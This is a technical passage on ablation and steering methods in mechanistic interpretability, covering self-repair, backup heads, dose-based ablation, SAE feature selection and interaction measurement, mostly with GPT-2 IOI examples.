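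They used steering instead, which adds a feature's direction d to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αmd

where m is the feature's highest recorded strength and α is 2 or −2. For each feature, they generated 72 responses and had another language model describe how they differed from normal responses. One feature in layer 9 was active in only 4.3% of samples from the default assistant, but in at least 97.5% for three of the four characters. Steering against it made a character sound more like the assistant, and steering against a second feature at the same time had the strongest effect.

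Because steering adds signal, other carriers of the concept can't mask its effect the way they can mask the effect of an ablation. However, steering can only show that a direction is able to produce a behaviour, not that the model normally relies on it. Setting α to −2 also differs from ablation, because it subtracts twice the feature's highest strength even on tokens where the feature is inactive.

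A push that large, in almost any direction, can change the output. Danilov and colleagues tried 50 random directions in each of three layers, and between 20 and 36 in each layer changed the responses consistently enough to pass the filter used for real features. Most of those effects followed no clear pattern across types of prompt, and none made the model behave more like the assistant, so the control supports their more specific findings. But the study gives no figures for the preliminary check, so it is hard to judge how badly ablation failed. Ablating all the suspected carriers together would have addressed both of their objections while still testing necessity.

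### Compensation by later components

In the toy example with a ceiling, the two remaining features keep the same strength when the third is ablated. In a real model, later components may also behave differently after an ablation, which can hide its effect even if the SAE has captured the concept perfectly.

The backup name movers in the IOI circuit were an early example. Ablating one head at a time is a poor way to find such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well a ranking by single-ablation effect separates the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small from its other heads. The score was 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper reports a score of 0.94 when heads are ranked by how much their effect grows once the main heads are missing.

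McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls after the layer is ablated and later layers have responded. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the later layers that use its output.

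In their main example, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its value from other prompts, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grows new heads. The model's developers hadn't used dropout, a technique that randomly switches parts off during training, so the model hadn't learned to cope with missing parts that way.

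Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to individual attention heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the difference, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. It has been found when ablating many heads in later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied a great deal from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

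Part of the explanation is the rescaling that a transformer applies before computing its logits. The model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head often shortens the vector, which reduces the factor to S′ and enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

A small change in length can matter because it multiplies the whole logit. If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, rescaling adds 0.3 and removing the head subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, although no other component has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling might account for about 30% of self-repair. They could isolate it in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model, because the model's design means that no other component can respond to a missing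 head there. On the tokens where one such head contributed most, S/S′ was above 1 in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its value on other text, and in all cases when they set the output to zero.

Part of the remaining self-repair came from a few MLP neurons that normally oppose the head's contribution and do so less when the head is ablated. Different neurons did this on different prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

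### Treating an ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most components that appear to be backups oppose the signal all along, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing. To test this, they reduced the signal gradually instead of deleting it.

Their task was to judge whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. Let a(x) be a neuron's activation on one statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. The midpoint and contrast are

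m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

and setting the neuron to a value v gives it a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value.

Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. On the true statement m = 4 and Δ = −4, so setting the neuron to 4 gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and pushes the neuron well past its value for "false". On the false statement the contrast has the opposite sign, so zero ablation gives a dose of +2, which doubles the original signal. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose on an individual pair can be far from 0.

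Ahmad and colleagues studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for 53 to 57% of the difference between the scores for "true" and "false". They then searched the model's weights for other directions that raise or lower the scores for words such as "true", "false", "wrong" and "lie", without looking at how those directions behaved.

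To measure the contribution E of such a direction, they first set the main neurons to a chosen dose and recorded the margin, meaning the score for the right verdict minus the score for the wrong one. They then repeated the run with the direction's activation replaced by its value on the partner statement, where the main neurons had received the same dose. The fall in the margin is E, so a positive value means that the direction supports the right verdict. They proposed that

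E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the direction's contribution when the main neurons carry no signal, and γ is the strength of its response to them. If γ is negative, the direction works against the main neurons, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, it passes their signal on, and they call it a relay.

Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The high share of counterweights may reflect how Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions. They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error at the test doses was about 9% of the direction's full range. The models showed the same kind of response before instruction training.

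### Switching on or releasing an opposition

A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B shows why a gradual test is informative. Its contribution, added up over a true statement and its false partner, was about −2.1 in the unmodified model and +1.1 at a dose of −1. Comparing only those two measurements, one might conclude that the neuron switched on to rescue the answer. A straight line between them, with own = −0.5 and γ = −1.6, gives a different account of what happens in between:

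| Dose λ | Signal in the main neurons | Contribution if opposition is steady | Contribution if a backup switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| 0.5 | Halved | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| 0 | Removed | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| −0.5 | Half reversed | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| −1 | Fully reversed | +1.1 | +1.1 |

The values between the endpoints are illustrative. A backup that switches on would stay at its resting value until the signal had gone and then rise, whereas steady opposition would start to weaken as soon as the signal did. If the neuron steadily opposes the main neurons, removing the signal raises its contribution by 1.6 but leaves it pushing slightly towards the wrong verdict. It pushes towards the right verdict only after the main neurons have started pushing towards the wrong one.

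If a backup is inactive until another component fails, ablating the backup alone has no effect, and only a joint ablation can reveal it. Ablating a counterweight alone should improve the model's answer, so a component whose ablation raises the logit difference may help explain why another ablation had a small effect. Experimenters shouldn't discard such a component as noise.

The results fit a gradual response much better than a sudden one, but they don't establish that the response is exactly linear. A curve with one extra term predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 considerably better than the straight line. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the formula no longer holds. The formula also assumes that only the main neurons' signal changes, and interactions complicate this. In the models with two main neurons, changing both at a small dose altered the counterweights by more than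 the sum of the effects of changing each one separately.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether rescaling could explain the changes they measured. Rescaling multiplies every contribution by the same positive number, so it can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one. They examined one direction in each of three models on 50 pairs of statements, and rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in any model.

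That is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because the two figures measure different quantities. Rushing and Nanda measured how much of a lost logit comes back, and rescaling can restore some of it by enlarging all the remaining contributions together. Ahmad and colleagues investigated why one direction's contribution changed. They also replaced activations with values from a similar statement, which may alter the length of the residual stream less than setting a whole head to zero would. Rescaling is still a plausible explanation for part of a small effect, especially after zero ablation. An experimenter can check by holding S at its original value and measuring the effect again.

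The true-or-false task is a narrow basis for a general theory, since it involves a single answer token and directions chosen for their connection to truth. Ahmad and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already assigned roles to the heads. They varied the signal in name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, responded most strongly, with γ = −0.89, about seven times the next largest. McDougall and colleagues had earlier shown that this head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, as one would expect of a counterweight.

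Two of the other three heads, both backup name movers, barely responded. The third, head 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7, so it seems to have been reacting to the main heads largely through 10.7. The count of seven depends somewhat on choices in the analysis. When they left the unmodified model out of the fit, two of the later heads no longer passed, but a head that the name movers can't influence passed. With different reference values, all ten passed.

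The dose from an ordinary ablation also varied widely in the IOI test. Setting head 9.6 to its average gave a typical dose close to 0, as intended, but the dose was below −1 or above 1 on 40% of the prompt pairs. For head 9.9, it was outside that range on only 8% of pairs. The same method can therefore intervene quite differently on two heads with the same role, which is another reason to compare their effects prompt by prompt before concluding that one matters less.

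## Choosing a set of features and ablating it

A joint ablation subtracts several features in the same run:

x′ = x − Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

where the sum covers every feature i in a chosen set. Trying every possible set is out of the question. Thirty candidate features have 2³⁰ subsets, just over a billion, so at 100 runs per second a single prompt would take four months. Limiting the search to sets of exactly ten still leaves 30 million. In an SAE with 16,384 features, there are 134 million pairs alone. Experimenters therefore score the features one at a time and ablate the highest-scoring ones together. Each way of scoring tends to miss certain carriers.

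### Ways to choose the set

The simplest score is the effect of ablating each feature on its own. This works for features that contribute separately or in series, but misses redundant ones. In the earlier example of three features with strength 0.8 and a ceiling of 1.5, all three would score zero.

Gradients can estimate the same single-feature effects with less compute. One backward pass gives the slope ∂m/∂fᵢ of the metric for every feature, and the estimated effect of removing feature i is fᵢ · ∂m/∂fᵢ. The estimate is poor wherever the metric is flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example equivalent to the function 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1 its slope is only 0.034, but setting x to zero lowers the output by 0.993. Attention weights close to their limits cause the same problem in a transformer. *AtP* (2024) also describes components whose effects do not show up in the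 gradient because their direct effect on the output and their effect through later components cancel.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error in gradient estimates for heads and neurons to non-linear steps later in the network. A second-order term corrects for gentle curvature, but in the example above it raises the estimate only from 0.034 to 0.118. Recalculating the correction at several points between the original and replacement values is more accurate. Even perfect estimates of each component's individual effect would leave out interactions, and Zhang and Wang point out that estimating every pairwise interaction takes a number of calculations that grows with the square of the number of components.

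Integrated gradients deal with the flat region by averaging the slope as the features rise together from zero to their actual strengths. In the three-feature example, the slope is 2 until the sum reaches the ceiling, 62.5% of the way up, and 0 after that. Each feature therefore scores 0.8 × 2 × 0.625 = 1.0, and the scores add up to the joint effect of 3.0. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a related method for connections between components, which averages the slope as the input changes gradually from one prompt to another.

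This method can also miss a backup. *IG2* (2024) gives the example max(x₁, x₂ − 1), which outputs 3 when both inputs are 3. Removing x₁ lowers the output to 2, removing x₂ changes nothing, and removing both lowers it to 0. As both inputs rise together from zero, x₂ − 1 stays below x₁, so x₂ gets a score of zero. *IG2* changes the path and the starting point to give x₂ a score above zero. Another option is to remove x₁ first and search again.

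Experimenters can also rank features by how closely their directions align with a probe for the concept. This score ignores how active a feature is, so it can favour features that are almost always off. Tiwari and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 16 features in their test of deceptive true-or-false answers:

| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| 16 features from a learned mask | 17.6% |
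| 16 features high on both probe alignment and gradient | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest gradient | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |

The learned mask gave each feature a weight between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the weights to reproduce the probe's output from as few features as possible, so the mask accounted for both alignment and activity. Only three of its 16 features were among the 16 most aligned with the probe. The gradient ranking used the average size of ∂m/∂fᵢ without multiplying by fᵢ, so it too ignored activity, which may partly explain its poor result. All the probe-based methods miss features that influence the answer but contribute little to the probe's output.

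Another approach is to group features that are active together. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this approach to find groups for countries, words and relations in Gemma-2-2B. For each prompt, they kept the five most active features at each token and linked features in adjacent layers whose activations across the tokens had a correlation above 0.9. They then dropped features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text. Each connected cluster became a candidate group.

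This method misses weakly active features and very common ones. The common ones may matter a great deal, since ablating them made Deng and colleagues' model produce incoherent text. The method also misses features that carry the concept at different tokens, such as one active at the word "left" and another at the end of the prompt, and alternatives that are never active together, such as the separate features for "l" and "L". It can also include irrelevant features, because two features that are active only on the same single token of the prompt have a correlation of 1, whatever they represent.

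The last option is to remove a whole subspace instead of choosing features. If q₁ to qᵣ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it, then

x′ = x − Σⱼ (x·qⱼ)qⱼ

This extends the earlier projection formula to several directions, with the same risk of damaging other concepts. It works no matter how the SAE has divided the concept, but it misses any copies outside the subspace. Tiwari and colleagues' probe direction is a one-dimensional case. Removing it flipped about as many answers as removing the mask's 16 features, so those features seem to account for most of that direction's effect.

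### The cumulative ablation curve

After ranking the features, the experimenter ablates the top k for increasing values of k and plots the metric against k. The ranking and the ablations should use different prompts, because some features rank highly by luck. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of their statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating the 28 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, while ablating 28 that ranked highly only for probe alignment flipped 8.5%.

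Each point on the curve also needs a comparison with random sets matched for size, frequency and strength. Tiwari and colleagues matched theirs only for size, so the flip rate of 0.8% is a weak baseline. The number of random sets matters too, because a chosen set that is no different from a random one still has a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of having a larger effect than all of 20 random sets.

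The table shows the logit difference for three hypothetical sets of three features:

| Features ablated | Separate contributions | Shared signal with a ceiling | Other carriers outside the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

A straight line suggests that the features contribute separately. A flat start followed by a sudden drop suggests redundancy, although the feature removed just before the drop may instead be important on its own and have been ranked too low. Ablating that feature alone will show which is the case. If the curve falls and then levels off, the next features in the ranking don't carry the behaviour. The remaining behaviour may depend on features ranked even lower, the SAE's error, or another layer or token position.

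Features rarely contribute equally, and if the largest contributors are ablated first, the curve flattens even when the features don't interact. The running total of the features' separate effects is therefore a better baseline than a straight line. A curve that falls faster than this total is evidence of redundancy, and one that falls more slowly is consistent with features in series or compensation by other parts of the model.

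Accuracy can drop suddenly even when every ablation reduces the logit difference by the same amount. If the logit difference starts at 3.0 on every prompt and each ablation lowers it by 0.5, accuracy stays at 100% through the first five ablations and then collapses. Plotting the logit difference instead shows the steady decline.

Ablating more features can also reduce the effect. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% with 96 features ablated, then fell to 10% with 126, because the last 30 pushed the answer the other way. Testing only the full set would have shown about a third of the peak effect.

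Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern in a probe that identifies actions in video clips. For one SAE, removing the ten features with the largest probe weights lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, but removing the top 100 lowered it only to 16.1%. They attribute such reversals to features with positive and negative weights. They changed only the probe's input, so the result applies to the probe, not the video model.

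### Features for in-context learning

Small sets of features can have very large effects. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that Gemma-2-2B has to infer from the prompt. They used three types of SAE for layer 12, each with about 65,000 features. For each task, they selected features that were active at the last token on at least 90% of all prompts. Each feature also had to reach that 90% rate within at least 90% of the prompt families, which are groups of prompts that share a template and examples.

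They then ablated each set at the last token, keeping the SAE's error in place. All the test prompts were ones the model normally answers correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The table gives the accuracy after ablation, with the number of features in brackets:

| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed an earlier sequence | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
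| Give the label that goes with certain words | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Apply a rule about made-up categories | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translate a word | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

Accuracy fell by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points. For each combination, Hoang and colleagues also ablated 20 random sets matched for size, frequency and strength, which left average accuracy between 92.1% and 98.7%. In the labelling task, ablating nine TopK features left accuracy at 18.4%, compared with 93.6% for the matched random sets. This is strong evidence that the chosen features matter for these tasks. Larger sets did not always have larger effects. Ablating the 78 ReLU features lowered accuracy far less than ablating the 20 Matryoshka features on the same task.

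The result doesn't show whether the features are redundant. Hoang and colleagues ablated each set as a whole, so one of the nine labelling features could account for most of the fall, or all nine could be necessary. The result also doesn't show how specific the features are to one task. The overlap they report between the TopK sets implies that four of the five copying features are also labelling features. Those four may help the model look things up in the prompt, or produce a short answer of any kind. Their selection rule also excludes any feature for the particular word the model has to copy, because that word changes from prompt to prompt.

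A separate experiment on induction produced a much flatter curve at the same layer of the same model. Induction is the ability to continue "A B … A" with "B". The experimenter trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features and ranked them by how much more active they were on 2,000 such sequences than on controls. The model's accuracy was about 58% before ablation.

| Features ablated | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Average fall per added feature |
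|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 8.9 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 0.05 |

Random sets of 50 features lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the effect is probably real. But the last 25 features added little, and the model kept more than 80% of its original accuracy. Either most of what the model needs for the task must be outside the top 50 features, or the model can replace what was removed. Removing the top 50 features of two more SAEs, trained with different random seeds, lowered accuracy by 18.8 and 12.2 points. Li found that many single ablations don't carry over between seeds, and the effect of ablating a set also seems to vary between seeds, at least in size.

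In Hoang and colleagues' experiment, ablating five features lowered the model's performance by 35 points on the copying task, which closely resembles induction. The SAEs, prompts and selection rules all differed between the two experiments, so it's impossible to say which difference explains the gap. But the comparison is a good reason not to treat a flat curve from one ranking as proof that no small set of important features exists.

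### Fifteen name features in GPT-2 small

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) returned to the IOI task in GPT-2 small to look for features that identify the right name. He trained an SAE with 1,024 features on layer 9 at the last token, using 2,000 prompts made from 16 names. For every name, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less active when it was the repeated name. Ablating such a feature lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when its name was the answer, and had essentially no effect on other prompts.

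Munigety then ablated the most selective features together:

| Features ablated | Average logit difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 3.54 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

This curve doesn't show that the network has redundant pathways for the task, as he concluded, though that may be true. Features for different names represent different concepts. When the answer is "Mary", the feature for Mary matters and the features for Carol and Tom are weak or inactive, so ablating all fifteen features removes about one relevant feature per prompt.

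The separate effects of ablating the first ten features, each measured on prompts for its own name, range from 0.30 to 1.16 and add up to 6.51. If the features don't interact and each of the 16 names is the answer equally often, ablating all ten should lower the average logit difference by 6.51 / 16 = 0.41. The observed fall was 3.71 − 3.32 = 0.39, so the first ten features behaved almost exactly like separate features for separate names. Ablating the next five as well had no visible further effect, but Munigety reports separate effects only for the first ten, so it isn't clear whether those five were weak or something compensated for their removal.

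Accuracy adds little information. It dropped to 98.4% after the first ablation and stayed there, as expected when the average prompt starts 3.7 logits ahead and most of the steps that affect this lead reduce it by about 0.7.

The separate effects are better evidence that the model can do without any one of these features. Losing 0.67 out of about 3.7 leaves most of the model's preference for the right name. Some of the rest may come from features that the selection missed. When Munigety tested eight new names, the most active features were three that weren't on the original list. One of them responded most strongly for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. Features shared by several names could also carry part of the signal for "Mary", but a ranking by selectivity for one name would place them low.

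Other parts of the signal reach the last token after layer 9. Name mover 10.0 and six of the eight backup name movers are in layers 10 and 11, and they copy the name from its own position in the sentence, so an ablation at the last token in layer 9 cannot remove what they add.

Selectivity also predicted a feature's effect poorly. The feature for Sid was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, but ablating it caused a drop of only 0.34 logits. The feature for Jane had a selectivity ratio of 19, and ablating it caused a drop of 1.16 logits. Across the ten features, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56, although ten features are too few to support a general rule.

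A better test of redundancy would use only prompts whose answer is "Mary", rank the features that are active on them, and compare the cumulative curve with the running total of their separate effects. In any study, reporting how many of the ablated features are active on each prompt would reveal this problem. It could also arise with relations, since a set of features for "left of", "above" and "inside" might contain only one relevant feature for any prompt.

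### Checking whether the SAE contains the right features

If a cumulative curve levels off early, the SAE may not have any set of features that captures the concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested this on IOI by comparing SAEs with a dictionary built from known labels. They described each prompt by the right name (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos), and approximated an activation as

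a ≈ average + u(IO) + u(S) + u(Pos)

The vector for "Mary" as the correct name is the average activation on prompts where Mary is the answer minus the average over all prompts. Because the experimenter decides what each vector stands for, a dictionary of these vectors is a standard that the SAE should come close to. The same method would work for "left of", given enough prompts with and without that relation.

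Makelov and colleagues applied two tests to groups of heads with the same role in the IOI circuit. To test sufficiency, they replaced the heads' outputs with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the logit difference remained. To test necessity, they kept the SAE's error but replaced the reconstruction with the average activation, which removes the prompt-specific information in the features. If the model still does well, the error or another part of the model holds enough information for the task, and ablating that SAE's features at that location can't prevent the model from doing the task, whichever features are chosen.

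Basic SAEs trained on IOI prompts did well on both tests, but SAEs trained on general web text did not. An experimenter using a general-purpose SAE should therefore run the necessity test before working on rankings.

Passing both tests shows only that the relevant information is somewhere among the features. To find out whether a few features carry it, Makelov and colleagues removed one feature and added another to try to change one property of a prompt, such as changing the right name from "John" to "Mary". An edit counted as successful if the model gave the same answer as it did with the real activation from a prompt containing the new name. They also measured how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed, because an edit that overwrites everything would succeed without isolating the name.

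Basic SAEs were much worse at this than the labelled dictionary, and allowing larger edits helped only slightly. The newer gated and TopK SAEs came close to the dictionary when trained on IOI prompts. They did best when the method chose the features that brought the activation closest to the target, rather than those whose activity best matched the name. Several features may represent "John", each active in different contexts, so choosing the one that best matches the name can leave the others in place.

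## Finding backup components and measuring interaction

A cumulative ablation curve can show that the members of a set don't contribute separately, but not which ones depend on each other. Finding that out means comparing particular joint ablations with the separate ones. If E(a) is the fall in the metric when carrier a is ablated, and E(a, b) is the fall when a and b are ablated together, their interaction is

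I(a, b) = E(a, b) − E(a) − E(b)

The difference E(a, b) − E(a) is the effect of ablating b in a model that has already lost a. The interaction is therefore the amount by which losing a changes the effect of losing b, and it is the same with a and b swapped. For three carriers,

I(a, b, c) = E(a, b, c) − E(a, b) − E(a, c) − E(b, c) + E(a) + E(b) + E(c)

This is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the three separate effects and the three pair interactions. Larger sets follow the same inclusion-exclusion pattern, with signs that alternate by subset size. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that a joint effect always equals the sum of the separate effects and the interactions of every subset of two or more.

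Suppose an early head c determines which name to copy, and either of two later heads, a and b, can copy it. The logit difference is 3.0 if c and at least one of a and b are intact, and 0 otherwise.

| Ablated | Effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | |
| b | 0 | |
| c | 3.0 | |
| a and b | 3.0 | 3.0 − 0 − 0 = 3.0 |
| a and c | 3.0 | 3.0 − 0 − 3.0 = 0 |
| b and c | 3.0 | 3.0 − 0 − 3.0 = 0 |
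| a, b and c | 3.0 | 3.0 − 9.0 + 3.0 = −3.0 |

Heads a and b are perfect substitutes, with an interaction of 3.0. Comparing only the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect would miss this, because both are 3.0, as if the heads contributed separately. The three-way term cancels the interaction because a and b can replace each other only while c is working.

### Two meanings of "redundancy"

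Papers use "redundancy" for two opposite cases. In one, components on parallel paths can substitute for each other, so ablating them together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the other, components along a single path carry overlapping information, so the joint effect is smaller than that sum.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) use the word in the first sense in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. They ablated pairs of units in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and looked for pairs whose joint effect exceeded the sum of their individual effects. For one pair, more than half of the images of the digit 6 were misclassified only when both units were missing. But they counted misclassified images, so two units with separate contributions could give the same result if the correct digit still scored slightly higher than the others after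 losing either one.

The IOI circuit has clear cases of overlap along a path. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced head outputs in GPT-2 small with their values on prompts without a repeated name, and measured the interaction between each of the four S-inhibition heads and each of the nine earlier heads that detect the repetition. All 36 interactions were negative, as expected if the S-inhibition heads rely on information from the earlier heads.

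The sign of an interaction doesn't always show how two components are related. Ablating the negative name mover head 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 once S-inhibition head 8.6 is ablated. The interaction is +0.63 even though neither head can perform the other's function, because 10.7 lowers the logit difference less without 8.6.

An interaction can also be negative because ablating one group of components makes the other harmful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 and ablating all the other heads lowered it by 1.44, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The interaction between the two groups is about −2.5. Without the circuit, the other heads push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference. It is therefore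 worth reporting each carrier's effect before and after the other is ablated, as well as the interaction.

### A single-cell model with joint effects below the sum

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) uses "redundancy" in the second sense. It studies Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells. Kendiukhov chose eight sets of three SAE features, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven of the sets, all three features were linked to the same biological process, such as cell division. He ablated every combination of features within each set in 200 cells and measured the change in layer 17 features.

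In 4,703 of 5,000 measurements with a significant effect, ablating all three features together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect was about equal to the sum in 290 cases and larger in 7. For the seven same-process sets, the joint effect averaged 75% of the sum for pairs and 59% for all three features.

Kendiukhov concludes that the features carry copies of the same information, and that the model has no logic gates that need several of them at once. The results don't support either conclusion well. Copies that could replace one another would make the joint effect larger than the sum of the single-feature effects. A gate that needed all three features would make the joint effect a third of that sum, because ablating any one feature would remove the whole effect.

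Overlap along a path is a more likely explanation, because the features come from successive layers. In a companion paper on the same model, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov found that 80% of the significant effects of ablating a feature were reductions in later features. In one example, a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 drove another in layer 5, which drove a cell-division feature in layer 17. If ablating the first feature has already weakened the second, the second ablation has less left to remove. The fact that a layer 17 feature can't fall below zero may also contribute.

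The drop from 75% for pairs to 59% for triples is smaller than pairwise overlap alone would produce, so it doesn't support Kendiukhov's suggestion that overlap deepens as more features are ablated. If each feature has a separate effect of 1, a pair ratio of 75% means a joint effect of 1.5 and an interaction of −0.5. Three features form three pairs, whose interactions would reduce the joint effect from 3 to 1.5, or 50% of the sum. The observed 59% is higher, so the three-way interaction is, if anything, positive.

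### Conditional co-ablation

Measuring every interaction is impractical, but an analyst who already knows some of the components behind a behaviour can ask a narrower question: which others become important when those are gone? Gong and colleagues proposed a method for this in July 2026 in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. It has six steps:

1. Choose a primary set S of components known to carry the behaviour. For IOI, this is the three name movers.
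2. Run the intact model and record its logits.
3. Ablate each candidate on its own and record how the logits change.
4. Ablate all of S together and record the logits as a new baseline.
5. Ablate S and each candidate together, and record the change from the new baseline.
6. Subtract the size of the change in step 3 from the size of the change in step 5, and rank the candidates by the result.

The size of a change is

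size = Σₜ p(t)(vₜ − v̄)²

averaged over prompts. Here p(t) is the intact model's probability for token t, vₜ is the change in that token's logit, and v̄ is the average change weighted by p. A shift that moves every logit equally counts as zero, and changes to very unlikely tokens count for little. The experimenter doesn't need to specify a right answer.

A candidate's effect in step 5 differs from its effect in step 3 by the sum of all its interactions with members of S. With three name movers in S, there are seven interactions: three pair interactions, three three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. The method measures their total without computing each one.

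The comparison is necessary because a dormant backup has no effect when ablated alone, so it looks identical to an irrelevant head. A simple formula shows that gradients can't tell them apart either:

output = q + (1 − q)u

The variable q is 1 when the main head is present and 0 when it is missing, and u is the backup's activation. With q = 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of u. Ablating the backup therefore has no effect, and the gradient with respect to u is zero, as for a head that does not appear in the formula. With q = 0, the output is the backup's activation, u.

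This argument applies to scores that consider each head in isolation, but comparing heads can reveal more. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers. This ranking used only the intact model and recovered the known backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did, though it also requires knowing which heads are the name movers.

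### Results on the IOI circuit

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with 96 IOI prompts at a time, setting ablated heads to zero. The average logit difference was 2.57 before ablation.

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, so more than half of the joint effect appears only when both groups are ablated. About half of the original logit difference remains even then, so these eleven heads aren't the only components that produce it.

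The backups also account for only part of the compensation. In the intact model, the name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the logit difference. After they were removed, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The direct contribution of the other 133 heads rose by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39, which is compatible with the release of steady opposition that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

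The method recovers the backups with an AUC of 0.941, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. The best score based on individual heads in the intact model, a refined gradient estimate, had an AUC of 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the name movers were removed, without subtracting their original effect, gave 0.758. Mean ablation gave 0.974, so the result doesn't depend on using zero as the replacement value.

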